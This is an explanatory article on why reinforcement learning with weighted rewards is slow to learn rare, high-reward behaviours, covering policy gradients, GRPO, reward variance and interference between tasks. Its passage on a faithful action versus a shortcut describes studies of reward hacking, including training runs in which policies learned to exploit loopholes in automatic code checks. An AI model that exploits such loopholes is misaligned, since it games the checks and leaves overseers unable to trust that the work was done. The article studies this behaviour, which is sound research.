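# Learnability and reward size in reinforcement learning with weighted rewards

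## How a weighted reward becomes a change in behaviour

Reinforcement learning trains a system by letting it act, scoring the result with a number (the reward), and adjusting the system so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely. Engineers use it to train game players, robot controllers and language models that solve mathematics problems. They usually want several things at once, such as an answer that is both correct and short, so they commonly use a weighted reward, which multiplies each reward by a number representing its importance and adds the results. Even if they give a hard behaviour a large weight, the system often learns the easy, low-weighted behaviour first, and sometimes learns nothing else.

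The policy is the rule, here usually a neural network, that gives each possible action a probability. A rollout is one complete attempt at a task, sampled from the policy, such as one game, one walk across a room or one written answer. The expected reward, J, is the average reward over all the rollouts the policy might produce, with each counted in proportion to its probability. Training aims to raise J.

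Suppose an easy behaviour has a reward of 1, a hard behaviour has a reward of 10, and anything else has a reward of 0. Before training, the policy produces the easy behaviour in 10% of rollouts, the hard behaviour in 0.1%, and neither in the rest. The expected reward is then J = 0.1 × 1 + 0.001 × 10 = 0.11. The hard behaviour contributes only 0.01 to this total, despite its larger reward.

### The push on a single action

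The simplest policy makes one choice. It holds one adjustable number θ(a), a logit, for each action a, and the softmax rule turns the logits into probabilities:

π(a) = exp(θ(a)) / Σ_b exp(θ(b))

Raising one logit makes its action more probable and all the others less so. Differentiating gives the amounts. As θ(a) rises, π(a) grows at the rate π(a)(1 − π(a)), and the probability of any other action b falls at the rate π(a)π(b). Since J is the sum of π(b)r(b) over all actions, where r(b) is the reward for b, its own rate of change is

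∂J/∂θ(a) = π(a)(1 − π(a))r(a) − Σ_{b≠a} π(a)π(b)r(b) = π(a)(r(a) − J)

This is the policy gradient for a single choice, the direction of change in the logits that raises J fastest. *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (Mei, Xiao and colleagues, 2020) analyses this update, in which each action's logit moves at every step by a small multiple of π(a)(r(a) − J).

The first factor is the probability of the action under the current policy. It multiplies the second factor, r(a) − J, which is the action's advantage, the amount by which its reward exceeds the policy's average. In the example, the easy behaviour gets a push of 0.1 × (1 − 0.11) = 0.089 and the hard one gets 0.001 × (10 − 0.11), or about 0.0099. The easy behaviour therefore gets nine times the push with a tenth of the reward. Both behaviours become more common, at the expense of doing neither, but the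 hard one becomes less likely relative to the easy one. A weight of 10 is too small to make up for the hundredfold difference in probability. The two pushes would be equal if the reward for the hard behaviour were about 82, and a larger reward would give the hard behaviour the bigger push.

Mei and colleagues prove more generally that the length of the gradient is at least the probability of the best action times the gap between the best attainable reward and the current J. Any bound of this type must include that probability. A policy that rarely chooses the best action can therefore have a gradient close to zero even when it is far from its best. In one of their examples, with three actions, training needs more than 7,000 steps to move away from a second-best choice.

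All this assumes an exact gradient. Real training is mostly on-policy, which means it estimates the gradient from rollouts that the current policy has just produced. If a behaviour appears in 0.1% of rollouts, only about one in 125 batches of eight rollouts will contain it. In every other batch, rewarding the behaviour with 10 or 10,000 leads to the same update, because no rollout earned the reward. A reward's gradient signal is the combined size and consistency of the updates it produces, and a larger weight increases only their size.

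### Scoring rollouts against each other

Much current training of language models uses Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for mathematics problems. The policy answers the same prompt G times (64 times in that work), and the advantage of answer i is

A_i = (r_i − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

Every token (a word or piece of a word) in the answer then receives A_i as its advantage. Because of the division, multiplying all rewards by ten does not change the advantages. For example, if a prompt has one pass-or-fail reward, the advantages are the same whether the reward for a pass is 1 or 10. In a group of two, the advantages depend only on the sign of the difference between the two rewards, as *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) points out.

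With several behaviours in one group the ratio of their rewards still matters, though in an unexpected place. Suppose that eight rollouts contain one hard success, three easy successes and four failures. The arithmetic gives these advantages:

| Pay for the hard behaviour | Hard success | Each easy success | Each failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.98 | 0.54 | −0.90 |
| 10 | 2.62 | −0.20 | −0.51 |
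| 100 | 2.65 | −0.36 | −0.39 |

Raising the pay fiftyfold raises the hard success's advantage by about a third, and no reward could lift it above √7, roughly 2.65. The larger effect falls on the easy successes. Once the hard behaviour pays more than 5, they score below the group's average, and this update makes them less likely. (The table assumes that the trainer adds the rewards first and standardises the total; standardising each reward separately gives other numbers.)

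That group contained a hard success, but when all rollouts in a group score alike, every r_i equals the mean, every advantage is zero, and the prompt contributes nothing to the update. *On Effectiveness and Efficiency of Agentic Tool-calling and RL Training* (2026) calls such cases zero-variance prompts. For a pass-or-fail reward with success rate p, the chance that all G rollouts score alike is p^G + (1 − p)^G. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) applies this formula to Big-Math, a collection of 215,608 problems, using success rates from 64 attempts at each problem by Llama-3.1-8B. With eight rollouts per prompt, 44% of the problems would give no signal, and with 64 rollouts 17% still would. For a behaviour with a success rate of 0.1%, the chance that all rollouts score alike is 99.2% at G = 8 and about 94% at G = 64.

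Bay and Yearick also calculate the size of the update when a group contains both passes and failures. With k passes among G answers, it equals √(k(G − k))/G times the difference between the average direction that favours the passes and the average direction that favours the failures. One pass in eight gives a multiplier of 0.33, against 0.5 for an even split. A hard prompt with a single success therefore gets an update about two thirds as large as a prompt of ideal difficulty, if the difference between the directions is similar in size. Most of the disadvantage of hard prompts comes from groups with no passes.

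*DAPO* (2025), a training recipe from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, deals with empty groups by sampling extra prompts and discarding those on which all answers pass or all fail. This keeps the batch full of useful comparisons, but the policy still learns nothing from the hard prompts that the trainer discards. *DAPO* also describes how clipping in GRPO limits the learning of rare behaviour. With the usual setting, an update gains nothing by raising a token's probability more than 20% above its value when the rollouts were sampled. This limit doesn't restrict a token at 0.9, but it holds a token at 0.01 to 0.012, whatever its reward. *DAPO* therefore raises the limit to 28%.

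### Two meanings of learnability

Learnability is roughly how fast training can improve a behaviour, starting from the current policy. Researchers use the word in two senses, and switching between them causes much confusion.

*LILO* (Foster, Sims and colleagues, 2025) defines learnability as the variance of a pass-or-fail reward, p(1 − p), where p is the probability that the policy passes. The variance is zero when the policy always fails or always passes, and peaks at 0.25 when it passes half the time. *LearnAlign* (2025) interprets p as how often there is a success to learn from and 1 − p as the remaining room for improvement. Because the outcome is scored as 0 or 1, this measure doesn't depend on the weight the designer gives the reward.

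A small step of size β along the policy gradient raises J by about β times the squared length of the gradient. Foster and colleagues show that, if certain terms are uncorrelated, this squared length is at most the reward variance times a factor for how sensitive the policy is to its parameters. Low variance therefore means slow improvement unless that factor is large, and high variance allows fast improvement but does not guarantee it.

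GRPO's division by the standard deviation removes the variance from that limit, as Foster and colleagues note, but rare successes are still at a disadvantage. For a policy with a single logit and very large groups, Bay and Yearick find that the expected update is proportional to √(p(1 − p)) with the division and to p(1 − p) without it. The update still shrinks with the division because the sensitivity factor in such a policy shrinks as p nears 0 or 1. At p = 0.1%, the update is about 6% of its maximum with the division and 0.4% without it. The division therefore helps the rare behaviour considerably if the group is large enough to include a success.

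The other sense of learnability is measured improvement. Pappalardo, Herr and Rocktäschel (2026), in *Anticipating the Consequences of Curriculum Decisions with Large Language Models*, define learning progress on a task as performance after some training minus performance before it. They value a policy by adding up its performance on all tasks, each multiplied by an importance weight. The weight then has its intended effect, since a gain of one percentage point on a task of weight 10 is worth as much as a gain of ten points on a task of weight 1. But progress can be measured only after the training that produced it, so people extrapolate from recent progress. Pappalardo and colleagues observe that past progress gives no basis for a guess about a task on which there has been none yet.

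A question can have high variance, p(1 − p), even when training on it does little or nothing to improve the model. Foster and colleagues give the example of asking a model whether a coin that someone has just tossed shows heads or tails. The model is right half the time, so the variance is as high as it can be, but there is nothing to learn. They also found that Oat-Zero-1.5B, which had already been through heavy reinforcement learning, still had plenty of training questions with high p(1 − p), yet further training on those questions barely improved it. They suggest several possible reasons, including limited capacity and forgetting old questions while learning new ones, but do not settle on one.

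*What Will Post-Training Fix?* (Duan, 2026) collected eighteen training runs on two small language models and measured how much each run improved on competition problems that the starting model solved in fewer than a tenth of its attempts. The rank correlation between starting success rate, p, and later gain was 0.19 for one model and 0.29 for the other. The correlations are the same for reward variance, because p(1 − p) ranks problems in the same order as p in this range. Independent runs agreed closely enough on which problems improved that a perfect predictor could have reached about 0.9, so noise is unlikely to explain the low correlations. However, the problems covered only a narrow range of difficulty, and they were held out from training, so the gains include whatever carried over from other problems. Even with these limits, p(1 − p) seems to indicate reasonably well whether a comparison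 is available to learn from, but only weakly predicts how much the policy will learn. *Manifold Bandits* (2026) likewise describes reward variance only as a practical proxy for the availability of learning signal.

### Neglect, trade-off and delay

A policy that ignores the behaviour with the larger reward may still be maximising the weighted reward. Suppose it must choose between a hard behaviour with a reward of 10 and an easy one with a reward of 1. If the hard behaviour would succeed 5% of the time even after the best possible training, an attempt yields 0.05 × 10 = 0.5 on average. The easy behaviour, at 95%, yields 0.95, so always choosing it maximises the weighted reward. A designer who wants a different result would need to change the weights. The hard behaviour would become the better choice if its reward rose above 19 at the same success rate, or if its success rate rose above 9.5%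 at the same reward.

Now suppose that the hard behaviour starts with a success rate of 0.1% but could reach 80% with enough practice. Fully learned, it would yield 8, more than eight times as much as the easy behaviour, so a policy that settles on the easy behaviour has failed to learn the better one.

Early in training, the two situations look alike. The formula π(a)(r(a) − J) still applies to the choice of which behaviour to attempt, where r(a) is now the average reward per attempt at the current skill level. The hard behaviour succeeds 0.1% of the time and has a reward of 10, so its r(a) is 0.001 × 10 = 0.01. If the policy attempts each behaviour half the time and the easy one already succeeds at 95%, J is 0.48, and the formula gives 0.5 × (0.01 − 0.48), or about −0.24, for attempting the hard one. Training therefore makes hard attempts rarer, which reduces practice and keeps the success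 rate near 0.1%. Each step is correct given what the policy can currently do, but the gradient contains no term for what it could do later.

Distinguishing neglect from a sound trade-off requires evidence about what is attainable. If training another way, such as on the hard behaviour alone or from demonstrations, produces a policy with a higher weighted total, the first policy was neglecting something. If nobody has found such a policy, the question stays open, because the search may have failed for the same reason as the original training. When one policy can perform both behaviours in full, there is no trade-off, and missing the hard one always loses reward.

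Failures of learning also differ in degree. A behaviour may never be learned, may be learned late, or may be learned less well than its weight implies. A weight of 10 does not mean that the policy will do something ten times as often. The shortfall is measured against the best attainable policy under the given weights. For example, if a hard behaviour with a weight of 10 could reach an 80% success rate but training stalls at 30%, the policy has chosen the right behaviour but earns an average reward of 3 instead of 8.

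It is hard to show from a finite training run that a policy would never learn the best action. Mei and colleagues prove that a softmax policy trained with exact gradients on a single choice always reaches the best action eventually. When rewards are scaled to lie between 0 and 1, they guarantee that the policy's expected reward after t steps is at most 1/(c²t) below the best action's reward, where c is the lowest probability the policy ever gives the best action. If c is 0.001, this bound is at least 1 for the first million steps, so it guarantees nothing during that time.

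The same ambiguity arises in experiments on language models. Chen and colleagues had described a group of mathematics problems as unlearnable because a model occasionally solved them but hardly improved on them. In *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?*, Chakma, Sakib and colleagues (2026) repeated the training with a small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, and found that it did improve on these problems, but slowly. The average reward rose by 0.042 per 100 training steps, compared with 0.112 on the problems that Chen's group had labelled learnable and 0.380 on the easy ones. Chakma's group also looked at 218 problems that the labelling procedure had set aside because they never earned a reward in at least one of five training runs. When the group later sampled 128 answers to each, the model solved 116 of the problems at least once. Their runs used much shorter answers than the original runs, so the exact rates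 may not apply to the original experiment.

Longer training does not always close the gap. *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training* (2026), which studies language models that learn from automatically checked answers, reports that models improve on some rare, hard problems only after many more steps than on the others. It also reports that, in a run on hard problems alone, extending training from 512 to 2,048 steps brought little improvement.

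## A choice among three actions in which the best one loses ground

An action with a higher reward can fall behind even with an exact gradient and only three actions. Mei and colleagues set the rewards at 1.0, 0.9 and 0.1 and trained a softmax policy with a step size of 2/5. When the policy started with 5% probability on the best action, 1% on the second-best and 94% on the worst, it was close to the optimum after 100 steps. It took more than 7,000 steps to get close when the starting probabilities of the best and second-best actions were swapped.

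The first update already shows the difference. At the bad start the average reward is J = 0.01 × 1.0 + 0.05 × 0.9 + 0.94 × 0.1 = 0.149, and at the good start it is 0.153. Each action's push is its probability times its advantage, π(a)(r(a) − J):

| | Best (reward 1.0) | Second-best (0.9) | Worst (0.1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good start: probability | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.94 |
| Good start: push | 0.0424 | 0.0075 | −0.0498 |
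| Bad start: probability | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.94 |
| Bad start: push | 0.0085 | 0.0376 | −0.0461 |

The best action has the largest advantage in both cases, about 0.85. But at the bad start, the second-best action gets 4.4 times as much push as the best one, because it is five times as likely and its advantage is only slightly smaller.

Both actions gain at first, since they take probability from the worst one. If we iterate the update, the best action climbs to about 3% by step 40. By then the second-best action has about half of the probability, and the best one starts to lose. It drops to about 0.35% near step 2,000 before a slow recovery begins. (Mei and colleagues plot the fall; the intermediate values here come from repeating their update.)

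Mei and Osband (2026), in *Delightful Gradients Accelerate Corner Escape*, return to this example and attribute the best action's fall to the presence of the worst action. Suppose the policy almost always chooses the second-best action, and chooses the best with small probability p and the worst with small probability q. The average reward is then about 0.9 + 0.1p − 0.8q. The best action's push is about 0.1p and the second-best action's is about 0.8q − 0.1p, so the best gains on the second-best only if p is more than four times q. The worst action lowers the average, which gives the second-best a positive advantage. The second-best action's push nearly equals that advantage because its probability is close to 1.

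### How large a reward would be enough

Mei and colleagues don't ask what reward would have rescued the best action, but their formula gives an answer. Let the best action pay R instead of 1.0. At the bad start J becomes 0.139 + 0.01R, and the first two pushes are equal when

0.01 × (R − J) = 0.05 × (0.9 − J)

This gives R ≈ 3.8. A smaller increase is enough, since the best action doesn't have to win the first step. From a starting probability of 1%, iterating the update with R = 2 makes the best action the most probable one in under 100 steps, compared with 7,000 or more when its reward is 1. The general form of the four-to-one condition is p/q ≥ (r(2) − r(3)) / (2(r(1) − r(2))), where r(1), r(2) and r(3) are the rewards from best to worst. Raising the best reward from 1 to 2 lowers the required ratio from 4 to about 0.36.

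Mei and Osband found the same dependence by reducing the gap between the two highest rewards. They simulated a similar problem with rewards 1, 1 − Δ and 0, starting from a policy that strongly favoured the second-best action. As they reduced Δ from 0.5 to 0.01, the time the best action needed to overtake the second-best grew faster than 1/Δ.

If the best action starts with a probability of one in a million and the second-best still has 5%, the best action needs a reward of about 36,000 for their first pushes to be equal. Doubling its reward to 2 would have almost no effect, since its push would be about 0.000002 and the second-best action's would be 0.038.

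One in a million is a realistic probability for a behaviour with several steps. A policy that must make 20 correct choices in a row, each with an even chance, succeeds with probability 1/2²⁰, or about one in 1,050,000. If only the complete sequence earns the reward, each further even choice halves that probability and doubles the reward needed to equalise the pushes. At 30 choices, that reward is nearly 40 million. Only the choices where the policy is unsure matter here, so a long answer in which most words are nearly certain can still be likely.

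### When the policy has to sample the action

An exact gradient includes every action in proportion to its probability, even if the action has never been sampled. With 512 rollouts per update, a one-in-a-million behaviour appears in about one in 2,000 updates. In the other updates, its reward has no effect, however large. When the behaviour appears, the large reward produces a large update, unless the trainer limits it, as GRPO does.

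While the rare behaviour is absent, rewards for common behaviour continue to change the policy. Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026), in *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, measured this effect in small language models they trained from scratch on text puzzles. In a typical puzzle, a key usually opens a chest, but sometimes the lock has changed and only a hammer works. After two failures with the key, the hammer is more likely to work. The researchers controlled how often the initial training games included this switch from key to hammer, then ran 200 reinforcement learning updates with 512 attempts each. Every solved puzzle earned the same reward.

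When the initial games included a switch to the hammer in 1 of 23 such decisions, 9 of 10 runs with small groups learned to switch. When the rate was 1 in 232 or lower, none of 90 runs learned to. In those runs, training also lowered the hammer's small initial probability by a quarter to a half, because the key kept earning rewards.

Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues could predict which runs would succeed from the expected number of groups of attempts in which at least one attempt switches and wins. A run had an even chance of success when that number was about 35. The total number of attempts mattered less, because a second success in a group adds little. On the same budget, 9 of 10 runs with groups of 4 or 16 learned the switch, but only 1 of 10 with groups of 256 did. With four or eight times the budget, 15 of 20 runs learned the 1-in-232 switch that no run had learned before.

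Unlike the three-action policy, these models benefit from sharing parameters across all nine tested puzzle rules. In most runs, the model learned to switch tools on all nine rules or on none. In one run, the model never tried the alternative tool on one of the rules during training, yet its probability of switching on that rule rose by 93 percentage points. The experiment did not vary the size of the reward, so it does not show how far a larger reward could have made up for the missing successes.

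### The guarantee and its constant

The guarantee that softmax policy gradient eventually reaches the best action builds on Mei and colleagues' lower limit on the gradient's length. If δ is the gap between the best reward and J, and c is again the lowest probability that the best action ever has, that length is at least cδ. With a step size of 2/5 and rewards between 0 and 1, each exact update raises J by at least a fifth of the squared length, so δ shrinks by at least c²δ²/5. It follows that 1/δ grows by at least c²/5 per step, and after t steps

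δ ≤ 5/(c²t)

Mei, Dai and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding the Effect of Stochasticity in Policy Optimization*, state the bound in this form. (The main theorem of the 2020 paper prints it without the 5, though an earlier step in its proof includes it.)

At the bad start, c is about 0.0035, and the bound falls below 0.1 only after about four million steps. A policy that always chooses the second-best action has a gap of 0.1, so until then the guarantee does not rule out a policy that is stuck on that action. The actual wait is hundreds of times shorter, so the bound is very loose here. From equal starting probabilities, c is at least 1/3, and the bound reaches 0.1 after 450 steps. Mei and colleagues also prove that the gap eventually shrinks no faster than in proportion to 1/t, so a better proof could improve only the constant.

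With a chain of decisions the constant can become astronomically bad. Li, Wei and colleagues (2021), in *Softmax Policy Gradient Methods Can Take Exponential Time to Converge*, construct a problem with many states, at most three actions in each, and rewards between −1 and 1. The policy starts with equal probabilities everywhere, training starts equally often from every state, and the gradients are exact. Even so, the number of steps needed to bring the average gap down to 0.07 is at least

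(c₁/η) × |S|^(2^(c₂/(1−γ)))

Here η is the step size, |S| is the number of states, and c₁ and c₂ are fixed constants. The discount factor γ, which the theorem requires to be above 0.96, reduces the value of later rewards. Rewards still matter roughly 1/(1 − γ) steps ahead, and this horizon appears in an exponent of an exponent.

The growth comes from delays that compound along the chain. A good choice early in the chain helps only if the policy also makes good choices later. Until the policy has learned those later choices, the gradient can shift probability from the good early choice to another one. Li and colleagues prove that the number of steps needed to learn each main state is at least roughly the number for the state two places earlier in the learning order, raised to the power 1.5. Ignoring constant factors, if the first state took 1,000 steps, the third would take at least about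 32,000, the fifth 5.6 million and the seventh 13 billion.

The theorem shows that slow learning can have causes other than a poor starting policy or noise. However, Li and colleagues designed the problem to be hard, so ordinary tasks may not resemble it.

### A faithful action and a shortcut

The action with the highest reward may also be one that the designer doesn't want. Geodesic, an AI alignment research group, published a three-action model of this case on the forum LessWrong. The first action is a faithful attempt at the task, which succeeds on 80% of tasks and so has an average reward of 0.8. The second is a shortcut that always gets a reward of 1 without doing the task. The third gets no reward.

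With exact gradients and equal starting probabilities for the first two actions, the policy moves to the shortcut. If the shortcut starts rare enough, the policy learns the faithful action first, but with enough further training it still switches to the shortcut, because the final choice depends on the rewards.

The condition from Mei and colleagues suggests that, with rewards of 1, 0.8 and 0, the shortcut starts to gain on a dominant faithful action once the shortcut is more than twice as likely as failure. The faithful action's lead therefore depends partly on the remaining failures, which training steadily removes.

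If two actions a and b have the same reward r, the one that is more likely early on stays more likely. The logarithm of their probability ratio, π(a)/π(b), changes at the rate (π(a) − π(b))(r − J). While a worse third action remains possible, r − J is positive, so the ratio keeps shifting toward the more likely of the two. As far as Geodesic knows, Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, were the first to prove this.

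Sampling makes the outcome less predictable. In Geodesic's simulations with small batches, runs from the same starting point ended in very different places, depending on which actions were sampled in the first few steps. Some runs found the shortcut early even from starting points that led to the faithful action under exact gradients. Geodesic states that the model does not prove that language models behave this way.

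Training runs on real coding tasks only partly support it. *SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) reports 325 reinforcement learning runs on programming problems whose automatic checks had loopholes, and measures the step at which at least half of the rollouts exploited one. Some models that exploited loopholes more often before training took longer to reach that point than models that exploited them less. With the same starting model, the time also varied with the order of the problems, the learning rate and the number of rollouts per problem.

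Deng and colleagues could still predict the timing with a simulator that tracks three kinds of behaviour on each problem: correct, exploiting and other. Unlike Geodesic's model, it also learns from real runs how outcomes on one problem change behaviour on the others. They fitted it to ten runs of a small model and predicted the median time for eight training recipes on a larger one with an error of 11.3%, compared with 23.5% for estimates from five real runs of each recipe. Starting probabilities therefore seem useful, but not enough on their own once many problems share a network.

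### Changing the update instead of the reward

Entropy regularisation adds a bonus for spreading probability over several actions, and some language model training also uses it. It replaces each reward r(a) with r(a) − τ log π(a), where τ sets the strength of the bonus. The bonus is larger for rarer actions. At τ = 0.1, an action with probability 0.35% gains 0.57, while one with probability near 100% gains almost nothing.

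The bonus hardly changes the first update in the three-action example, because π(a) still multiplies each action's update. The second-best action still gets four times the push that the best action gets. The bonus helps later, when the best action has become rare and its lead over the second-best is about 0.67 instead of 0.1. Mei and colleagues prove that with exact gradients the remaining gap shrinks exponentially.

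That gap, however, is measured against a different goal, the policy that maximises reward plus bonus. This policy chooses actions in proportion to exp(r(a)/τ), so at τ = 0.1 it chooses the best action 73% of the time and the second-best 27%. Mei and colleagues suggest training with the bonus first and then turning it off. Their bound on the first stage grows with e^(1/τ), which is about 22,000 at τ = 0.1 and about 10⁴³ at τ = 0.01. A strong bonus keeps this stage short, but at τ = 1 it leads to a policy that chooses the three actions 43%, 39% and 18% of the time. That is a good starting point for the second stage when there are only three actions, but a language model trained to a nearly even distribution over all possible texts would lose what it had already learned.

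These results also assume exact gradients, and Mei and colleagues leave the noisy case open. They add that entropy does not really solve exploration, because the bonus does not depend on what remains unknown. It favours all rare actions equally, even though most rare sequences are useless.

The natural policy gradient removes the probability factor by correcting for the way softmax turns logits into probabilities. With exact gradients, its update for a single choice is θ(a) ← θ(a) + ηr(a). At the bad start with η = 2/5, the best action catches the second-best in 41 steps. If the best action begins with a probability of one in a million, it takes about 270 steps. The speed depends directly on the difference between the rewards, so a larger reward for the best action helps it catch up faster, as a designer would expect. Li and colleagues take the contrast with their own slow example as support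 for practical methods related to the natural gradient, such as PPO (Proximal Policy Optimization).

The advantage reverses when the trainer samples actions. It then receives the reward only for the action it samples, and has to divide that reward by the action's probability to get the right average. Suppose it samples one action per step from the bad start. If the second-best action comes up first, its logit rises by 0.4 × 0.9/0.05 = 7.2, and its probability jumps from 5% to nearly 99%. The chance of ever sampling the best action after that is roughly one in 2,000. By the same arithmetic, about one run in eight ends on the best action, and about one in five samples only the worst action.

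In the 2021 paper, Mei and colleagues prove that sampled natural gradient can settle permanently on any action, whatever its reward. The ordinary policy gradient avoids this. If sampling keeps returning the same inferior action, the probability of choosing anything else shrinks roughly like 1/t. The sum of 1/t over all steps is infinite, so the policy is certain to try something else eventually. With the natural gradient, that probability shrinks exponentially and its sum is finite, so the policy may never try anything else.

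They also show that this trade-off is general. Unless an on-policy method has outside information about which action is best, it either is certain to reach the best action but converges no faster than 1/t, or converges faster and sometimes fails to reach it. Their analysis assumes that each action always returns the same reward. One way to handle the failures is to train several policies independently and keep the best. If one run in eight succeeds, about 22 runs give a 95% chance of at least one success.

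Mei and Osband propose another change, the Delightful Policy Gradient. It multiplies each action's contribution by a weight that depends on the action's advantage and rarity. The weight nearly removes the contribution of rare actions that score below average, which held the best action back in the three-action example. The policy escapes the same bad start much faster with this method. They also tested it on a network that classified images of digits, which they had first trained to give the same wrong digit for every image. The ordinary policy gradient recovered less well the longer this bad training had lasted, while the new method's final error stayed about the same. But the method does nothing to get an unsampled action sampled.

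Their proofs also require separate logits for every situation, and the method can fail when situations share parameters. In their example, one parameter sets the probability of an action in two equally common situations. The action earns 10 in the first and −100 in the second, and declining earns 0 in both, so the best shared policy never takes the action. The ordinary policy gradient learns this policy. The limiting version of the new method, which ignores every below-average action, still takes the action one time in eleven because its update drops the large penalty and keeps the small gain.

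## Two tasks learned by one network

Shared parameters can slow the ordinary policy gradient too. A network that learns two tasks uses many of the same parameters for both, so an update that improves performance on one may worsen it on the other, an effect called interference. *Ray Interference* (Schaul, Borsa and colleagues, 2019) showed that interference combined with on-policy training can keep performance on one task near zero for a long time while the network learns the other.

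The smallest example has two contexts and two actions. Action 1 earns a reward of 1 in context 1, action 2 earns 1 in context 2, and a wrong action earns nothing. Both contexts come up equally often. Training raises J = J1 + J2, where J1 and J2 are the success rates in the two contexts. One policy can reach 100% in both, so there is no trade-off between them.

### How a shared bias links the tasks

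The policy has three parameters. Only context 1 uses θ1, and only context 2 uses θ2. The third, θ3, is a bias toward action 1 that applies in both contexts, so it helps in the first and hurts in the second:

J1 = σ(θ1 + θ3)

J2 = σ(θ2 − θ3)

Here σ(u) = 1/(1 + exp(−u)), which is the softmax rule for two actions. Its slope is σ(1 − σ), so the two gradients are

∇J1 = J1(1 − J1) × (1, 0, 1)

∇J2 = J2(1 − J2) × (0, 1, −1)

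Schaul and colleagues measure interference by the cosine similarity of the gradients, which is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are perpendicular and −1 if they are opposite. The vectors (1, 0, 1) and (0, 1, −1) each have length √2, and their dot product is −1, so the cosine is −1/2 at every success rate.

Training follows the sum of the two gradients. The dot product of that sum with ∇J1 gives the speed at which J1 changes:

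dJ1/dt = 2J1²(1 − J1)² − J1(1 − J1)J2(1 − J2)

dJ2/dt = 2J2²(1 − J2)² − J1(1 − J1)J2(1 − J2)

The first term is the gain from a task's own rewards, and the second is the loss through the shared bias. Time t is the number of updates multiplied by the step size. The equations assume exact gradients and very small steps.

Suppose task 1 is hard, with a success rate of 1%, and task 2 is easier, at 30%. Then J1(1 − J1) = 0.0099 and J2(1 − J2) = 0.21. The hard task's success rate changes at 0.0099 × (2 × 0.0099 − 0.21), or about −0.0019, so it falls even though the two tasks have equal rewards. The easy task's success rate rises at about 0.086.

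Counting individual rewards gives the same result. With a step size of 0.1 and one rollout per context in each update, 100 updates at these success rates contain about one success on the hard task, which raises that task's logit (θ1 + θ3) by 0.2. They also contain about 30 successes on the easy task, each of which lowers the hard task's logit by 0.07 through the bias. Together, the easy successes lower it by about 2.1, more than ten times the increase from the hard success.

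### From interference to a plateau

Task 1 gets worse whenever 2J1(1 − J1) is less than J2(1 − J2), and the same condition with the tasks swapped makes task 2 worse. Schaul and colleagues call these two regions winner-take-all, because one task improves while the other stalls or declines. When both success rates are close to zero, a point lies in one of these regions if one rate is more than twice the other. If the starting points lie near zero and their angles in the (J1, J2) plane are uniformly distributed, about 59% of them fall in one of these regions.

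The learning speed is zero at four points. Learning moves away from (0, 0), where both tasks fail, and toward (1, 1), where both succeed. The other two points, (0, 1) and (1, 0), are saddle points, which attract learning paths from some directions and repel them in others. A path in a winner-take-all region approaches a saddle point, near which one task is almost perfect, the other is near zero, and both gradients are tiny.

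Solving the equations numerically from 1% and 30% shows how much this slows learning. The easy task soon approaches 100%, while the hard one falls to about 0.03%. The hard task then recovers, but it doesn't reach 50% until about t = 3,500, or 35,000 updates with a step size of 0.1. Trained alone, it would get from 1% to 50% by t = 54. Two tasks that each started at 15.5%, giving the same total, would reach 50% by about t = 9.

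The wait is so long because the easy task initially lowers the hard task's success rate. Once the easy task has almost stopped changing, the hard task's success rate grows at about 2J1², so halving it doubles the remaining wait. A lower start also gives the easy task more time to reduce it. If the hard task starts at 0.1% instead of 1%, the wait grows about a hundredfold, to roughly t = 390,000, whereas a separate policy would need only about nine times as long.

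Schaul and colleagues define a plateau as a point where total performance has been slowing down and starts to speed up again. They measure its flatness by the learning speed there, ε. In the two-task example, plateaus lie on the line J2 = 1 − J1 near the saddle points, and

ε = 2J1²(1 − J1)²

With one task at 1% and the other at 99%, ε is about 0.0002. In the numerical example it is about 3 × 10⁻⁷.

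### Why supervised learning has no such plateau

Schaul and colleagues compared this with supervised learning, in which the trainer shows the policy the correct action in every context. The two tasks still share the bias, and the cosine is still −1/2, but the size of the update is different. Under on-policy training, a task's update is proportional to J(1 − J). The factor J appears because the policy must choose the right action to earn the reward. In supervised learning the trainer supplies that action, so the factor disappears and the update is proportional to 1 − J.

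When the policy nearly always fails a task, 1 − J is close to 1, so supervised learning makes its strongest update where on-policy training makes almost none. The equation for task 1 becomes

dJ1/dt = J1(1 − J1)(1 − 2J1 + J2)

When the success rates start at 1% and 30%, the last factor is 1.28, so the hard task improves from the start and reaches 50% by about t = 4. Interference can still lower a success rate, but only if J1 is greater than (1 + J2)/2. This can happen only to the task with the higher success rate, so interference slows that task and lets the other catch up. There are no saddle points. Schaul and colleagues prove that the objective of supervised learning, the sum of the logarithms of the success rates, rises without a plateau.

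The factor J also explains why fast and slow learning can follow each other in the same run. When the success rate on the easy task is 50%, J(1 − J) is at its maximum and the easy task dominates the shared bias. At 99.9%, the easy task has almost no influence on the bias, but by then the network succeeds at the hard task too rarely to learn it quickly.

### What the training runs showed

Schaul and colleagues also trained many policies on sampled actions, with one sample per context in each update. In every run, the two tasks' starting success rates added up to 0.2. About 20% of the on-policy runs passed through a plateau with ε at or below 10⁻⁵. By the formula for exact gradients, that flatness corresponds to a success rate of no more than about 0.2% on one task and above 99.7% on the other. Runs with very unequal starting success rates were the most likely to hit a flat plateau.

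Very flat plateaus largely disappeared when the researchers removed either cause. To remove interference, they trained a separate network for each task or dropped the shared bias. To remove the link between performance and training data, they chose actions at random during training or used supervised learning. This supports the claim that ray interference needs both causes. Deeper or wider policy networks did not change the pattern.

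They then expanded the problem to eight contexts and eight actions. Most runs learned about three tasks before the first plateau. After that, the learning curves rose in steps, with one more task learned at each step and each plateau exponentially longer than the one before.

Schaul and colleagues offer two explanations for the growing waits. First, the success rates of the last tasks fall for the longest time while the network learns the others, so they end up far below their starting values. Second, the network has to learn each new task without damaging the earlier ones. If an update improves the new task but harms an old one, the next updates repair the old task and undo part of the improvement. Progress then comes only from parameter changes that leave the earlier tasks alone, and fewer such changes remain after each task is learned. The runs do not distinguish between the two explanations.

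Adding actions that are wrong in every context made the two-task problem easier. Training on either task lowers the shared bias of such an action, so here the shared parameter helps both tasks.

### How much extra weight the hard task needs
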